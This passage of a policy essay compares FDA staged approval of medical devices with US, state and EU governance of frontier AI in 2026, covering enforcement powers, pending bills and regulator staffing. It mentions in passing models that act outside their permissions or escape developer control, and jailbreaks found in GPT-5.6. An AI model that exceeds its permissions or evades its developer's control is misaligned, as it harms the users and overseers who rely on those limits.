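In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Such forecasts are very uncertain, but the reasoning is sound, and it suggests that a wait would harm a developer less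 than opponents might fear.

In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI*, Brinton instead proposes that companies use only publicly released models in their research, so that outsiders could examine every model that helps to build the next one. But this would reverse the order of a staged release, exposing the public to a model before the developer's own researchers had relied on it. If a model might ignore its permissions, it is safer to release it first to a few hundred closely monitored employees than to millions of customers.

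## Who could enforce the stages

A limit of 200 users or a 60-day wait protects nobody if a developer can ignore it without serious consequences. Device companies rarely can, because the law forbids it and hospitals and doctors would have to share the risk. Under the rules for frontier AI in late 2026, the power to stop a release and the job of collecting evidence mostly belong to different bodies.

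### What makes device stages binding

Device law bars the company with the heart-valve clip from shipping it to a hospital without premarket approval or an investigational device exemption. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act treats an unapproved high-risk device as "adulterated", and treats an investigational device the same way if the sponsor or an investigator breaks the study rules. In court, the FDA therefore has to prove only that the company had no permission or broke its terms, not that the clip is dangerous.

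A court can order the company to stop and let officials seize the clips. A first criminal offense can bring up to a year in prison, or up to three years if there was intent to defraud. The statute also allows civil penalties, which were originally capped at $15,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding. Those caps have since been raised for inflation. Criminal cases can cost far more. The maker of the Ancure graft, for example, agreed to pay $92.4 million.

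To find violations, FDA staff may enter any place where a company makes, stores or implants investigational devices, and may copy the study's records. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, they can see records that identify patients only if they have reason to suspect that consent was inadequate or that reports are missing or false.

The FDA can also disqualify an investigator who repeatedly or deliberately breaks the rules or submits false information, after giving written notice and a chance for a hearing. A disqualified investigator can no longer receive investigational devices or run any study that supports an application to the FDA, including drug studies. The agency then re-examines every application that contains the investigator's data. Suppose a cardiologist treated 12 of the 40 patients in the clip study and invented their scan results. The FDA would exclude the data from those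 12 and ask whether the data from the other 28 still show that the study is reasonably safe to continue. If they don't, the FDA can end the study, and it must do so immediately if there is a danger to public health.

The company's plan to sell the clip widely probably matters more than any of these penalties. The company can't do that until the FDA accepts its study data, so cheating puts the whole product at risk. This incentive is weaker when a company already has sales to protect, as the makers of Ancure and the ASR hip did.

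Hospitals and ethics committees (IRBs) do much of the daily enforcement. An IRB can block a study or withdraw its approval. Each investigator signs an agreement to follow the plan, discloses financial interests and explains why any earlier study they worked on was terminated. If an investigator breaks the agreement, the sponsor must promptly either correct the problem or stop sending devices and end the investigator's part in the study. A company that wanted to skip the FDA would still need a surgeon and a hospital to take part, which could end the surgeon's career and get the hospital sued.

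| What makes a device stage binding | Nearest equivalent for frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on shipping without permission | No federal statute, though officials have made requests and used export controls |
| Inspections of sites and records | Voluntary federal access to models, and European powers to demand documents and evaluate models |
| Disqualification of investigators and exclusion of their data | None |
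| Criminal and civil penalties | State fines for missing or false reports, and European fines |
| Need for acceptable data to reach the market | At most, an advantage in selling to federal agencies |
| Hospitals and IRBs | Customers' security teams, with no legal duty to check for a permission |

### The unpublished federal framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework required by Executive Order 14409 at the start of August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reports that a White House official confirmed this on August 3, a day before a meeting with industry. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it.

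The White House framework for testing AI models was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October Conner listed which models it covers as an open question. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the framework published and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. A small developer could therefore be judged by a standard that only its larger competitors have read.

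Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the classified standard for a covered frontier model and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process has the position and expertise to catch a mistake.

The FDA also both writes and applies standards, but it publishes its rules, often consults outside experts on new high-risk devices, and gives written reasons that a company can challenge. Unlike the FDA, the NSA would gain from early access to a model that finds software flaws, because the agency gathers foreign intelligence partly by exploiting such flaws.

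The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centers don't depend on AI developers for money because their contracts restrict outside work. But they do depend on federal agencies for money, and under the proposal the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting government pressure.

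The framework's other weakness is the choice of trusted partners. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define "trusted partner" or say how long early access should last, so the government and a developer could agree to restrict a model to a few partners indefinitely. One law firm was already advising clients to approach agencies and try to be selected. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly making its own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the other party's.

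The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish criteria based on what a partner does. For example, a regulator might admit organizations that maintain software used by at least a million people, can repair a serious flaw within a week and have a named person who reports incidents. A rejected applicant could then see which requirement it had missed. For a staged permission, partners should also be able to produce useful evidence, because a company that never reports problems is a poor choice for a first stage.

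A civilian body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, was already doing some of this work. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that CAISI had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models under agreements dating from 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, by which time the center had completed more than 40 assessments. A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order.

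Under Tillipman's proposal, CAISI would be responsible for a public standard, accredited outside assessors would test models against it, and the NSA would supply classified threat information in a confidential annex. She accepts that the tests should stay secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass. This division is sensible because developers can know what standard they must meet without seeing the tests.

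### Licensing without a license

Londoño, who opposes FDA-style approval, calls the current arrangement "a licensing system in disguise." In his account, Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with government officials and received assurances that it was safe. The government then restricted the model based on verbal evidence, without a report from an expert evaluation, and Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get it back.

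The Center for American Progress, which is much more favorable to regulation, similarly argues that several steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. It cites the restrictions on Anthropic's models and the GPT-5.6 preview, which OpenAI ended only after the administration gave what Axios called a green light.

The administration says the framework is voluntary. In the order, it rules out mandatory licensing under the framework and promises to work "hand-in-hand with American industry". Leading developers welcomed the order in June. OpenAI said it would give the government early access, and Anthropic called the order an important step. Models had also become very good at finding security flaws, which gave the administration a serious problem to deal with. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

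The critics are right about June and July, when two leading developers could not offer a model to everyone until officials were satisfied. Those episodes don't prove that every later release needed approval, but a company that has watched a rival lose its product for more than two weeks will probably ask officials first. It then bears most of the burdens of a license without knowing what evidence would qualify it for one, and it has little chance of winning an appeal because the order creates no rights a court can enforce.

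Tillipman adds that the government can make a voluntary system hard to refuse because it is also a major customer. She describes three ways this could happen:

1. Congress could make evaluation a condition of federal purchases, as it did when it required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use.
2. The president could order it, and officials could write it into purchasing rules.
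3. An individual agency could simply prefer bidders whose models have been through the process.

The third route, federal purchasing, is the least visible. A purchasing preference can become a requirement, as happened with the government's security program for cloud services. Contractors would pass the terms on to their suppliers, so a developer could be bound by them without signing a federal contract.

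Federal agencies could help enforce the stages by refusing to buy from any developer that skips one. Contractors would then do some of the checking that hospitals do for devices. But a developer that expects to earn more from an early public launch than from federal contracts could still skip a stage.

### Export controls as a lever

The administration could not simply have ordered Anthropic to get a license. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system with no plausible basis in statute. Export controls have a statutory basis, which helps explain why officials used them.

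According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the June directive cited "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and followed a disagreement about the jailbreak. The phrase matches wording in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law exempts most decisions under it from the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review, so the government can act quickly and its decisions are difficult to challenge.

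Its main advantage is speed. The government acted three days after Fable 5's release, whereas a device sponsor can take 15 working days to stop a dangerous study. Enforcing a staged permission would require the power to act at least as quickly as the government did.

In most other respects, export controls do not substitute well. They divide users by nationality, which is a poor guide to risk. The June directive would have cut off a Canadian engineer repairing a hospital's software in Ohio, but could have let an American criminal keep access. In practice, Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so both lost access.

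Export controls also produce no evidence. Officials created a rough first stage when they let some American organizations return to Mythos 5, but they did not publish what question those users should answer or what result would allow more users. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help with open-weight models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

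### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report when they release a new frontier model
- send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use
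- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while government bodies check their claims. The approach is meant to produce evidence for later policy.

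California can't use SB 53 to delay a release or limit it to 200 users, but it can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. If a developer promised in its framework to widen access only after a 30-day review, the state could enforce that promise. The developer could still rewrite the framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature later agreed to drop that ban and follow California more closely. Developers must publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them. The duties begin in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York will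 learn of serious incidents sooner than California usually does, but it won't be able to stop a release under this law either.

The fines are small for these companies. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million every 26 minutes.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has more force. It puts duties on any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and it presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

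Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. A developer that signs it sends the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each covered model, and agrees to release a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. The Code lists staged access as an example of a safety measure, but the developer decides whether to use stages and when to move to the next one.

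OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation, and for loss of control. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company has committed to consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training or a new integration raises the risk. A model that stays in use for 10 to 15 months may get only one or two scheduled reviews.

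Developers can use the same documents for both the EU and California. METR (2025) published a sample framework based mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53, but warned that it did not believe the sample reduced risks to acceptable levels. A developer could therefore do the required paperwork well and still have an unsafe model.

Unlike the two states, the EU can stop a release. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate a model and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million. The Commission might keep a model at an early stage by restricting it, but it would have to find a reason to intervene. Under a staged permission, the model would stay at that stage until the developer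 had shown why it should move on.

### Bills before Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and ban developers from deploying such models without taking part. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. Developers would not have to pass a test before deploying, so the bill is closer to compulsory testing than to a license. The department would also have to recommend a permanent system to Congress.

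In September 2026 the two senators were pressing for a vote on their AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Other senators were negotiating a separate draft, which Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports might let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws. By mid-month, there was almost no chance left to pass anything before the midterm elections, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

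Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has offered lawmakers. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have to report such a danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

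That threshold would suit emergencies, but it is too high for staging. In the four-stage illustration, the faulty model would seriously harm about 4 people among 20,000 users and 400 among 2 million. The government could not block the move to 20,000, since 4 is far below 50. It might be unable to block the move to 2 million either, because the draft reportedly follows the language of California's law, which counts only harm from a single incident.

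Anthropic's draft would also let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. A developer could still decline to rehire a strict evaluator. A regulator could prevent this by collecting the fee and assigning the evaluator itself.

The November outline *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) is modeled on nuclear safety and weapons procurement. Within six months, federal agencies would publish AI hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, along with the safeguards required at each level. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities. Makers of AI for high-risk military and intelligence work could face liability for concealing serious risks.

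The main weakness of voluntary staging is that the developer controls the evidence. Examiners inside the company would address this, but the outline includes no stated power for them to halt a release. Congress could add that power and limit the size of the first stage according to the model's hazard level. A model at the top level, for example, might start with 20 organizations instead of 200.

| Proposal | Main federal power | Status in early December 2026 |
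|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Ban deployment by developers that avoid testing | Introduced in 2025, not enacted |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Demand proof of reasonable care and block unsafe models | Under negotiation in September |
| Anthropic's draft | Block a model that poses an imminent catastrophe | Shown to lawmakers |
| SAFE AI Act | Evaluate models and block dangerous ones | Discussion draft |
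| MONITOR Act | Require approval before release | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluate models and block dangerous ones, with less prescriptive rules | Revised version published |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Set hazard levels and place examiners in companies | Policy outline with no bill number |

Hashim and colleagues note that the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act would not override stronger state laws. That is a marked change since June, when Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Representative Lori Trahan, now the sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, and a Republican colleague. In September, a coalition letter published by ARI (2026), an AI policy group, had urged Congress to keep state laws in place and to require independent evaluation both before a company uses a model internally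 and before release.

None of these proposals is likely to become law before the new year. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that AI bills were still in committee in December and that members were already discussing what the next Congress would do. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. These audits could produce useful evidence, but they would not authorize a release.

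### The powers and staff a regulator would need

The following minimum list is an illustration based on the device rules and the gaps described above. A regulator would need:

1. a statute that bans wider release of a covered model without permission, and that covers substantially retrained versions and close relatives of the model
2. published criteria for each stage, even if some of the tests stay secret
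3. access to the model, its logs and the developer's staff, and the right to question early customers directly
4. the power to freeze a release within hours, followed by written reasons, a prompt hearing and a right to go to court
5. the power to reject unreliable evidence and to disqualify evaluators who falsify it
6. fines large enough to outweigh the profit from launching early
7. protection for employees and customers who report problems.

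The Center for American Progress makes a related proposal for the fourth item, which would let the executive branch temporarily restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override.

The regulator could be fairly small. Suppose eight developers each release four covered models a year, and each model goes through the four stages in the earlier illustration. That makes 128 decisions a year. If each decision takes five people 20 working days, and a person works 220 days a year, the decisions alone would take about 58 people.

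| Work | Assumption | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Stage decisions | 128 a year, 100 working days each | 58 |
| Examiners inside companies | 3 at each of 8 developers | 24 |
| Incident desk | 2 people on duty at all times | 10 |
| Legal work, security, statistics and customer inspections | A fixed team | 30 |
| Total | | 122 |

At $300,000 a person, salaries and overhead would come to about $37 million a year, or a little over $1 million per model. Developers could cover this through fees, as device companies do for part of the cost of FDA review. Frequent retraining would raise the cost. If major updates required two more decisions per model, the regulator would need another 29 people.

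Recruiting these specialists would be harder than paying for them, because they can earn far more at the companies they would regulate. The government's workload would also grow sharply, since the 128 decisions in a single year would be about three times the number of assessments that CAISI had reported by May 2026. Tillipman says the center already lacks resources and a firm legal basis. Accredited outside assessors could do much of the testing, but federal employees would still have to make the decisions.

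### Developers in other countries

Device law reaches foreign companies through their importers. Whoever imports an investigational device must act as the foreign maker's agent and as the study's sponsor, or make sure that someone else does, so the FDA always has somebody in the United States to hold responsible. The EU's AI Act similarly requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. The FDA accepts data from a foreign device study if the study was sound and ethical and the agency can check the results, by visiting the site if necessary.

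The United States could also require foreign developers to have a representative, but a hosted model doesn't have to pass through customs. If a developer ignored the rule, a regulator could still act against the American cloud companies, app stores and resellers that offered its model. Banks and hospitals would probably avoid a model without permission, since their lawyers and insurers would object, but a criminal could connect to a server abroad or download the weights.

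RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on American releases could slow innovation and let Chinese rivals win. The strength of this objection depends on how far behind the rivals are. In May 2026, IAPS's *After Mythos* put China's AI about seven to eight months behind the American frontier.

If the regulator used its full 30 days for each decision in the four-stage illustration, a model would take about ten months to reach everyone, instead of the minimum of six. A Chinese model with similar abilities could appear two or three months before that, but defenders would already have had seven or eight months to repair their systems.

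The regulator could therefore shorten the later stages once a comparable model was freely available, but it should do so only for dangers that the two models share, such as skill at finding software flaws. If the American model also tended to act outside its permissions, the availability of a foreign competitor would not make that fault any less dangerous for the next 2 million users.

Regulators would also need to share their findings across borders, as the ASR hip case showed. Conner notes that it is unclear whether the secret American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, developers might have to deny Britain's AI Security Institute, which found the universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, access to their models.
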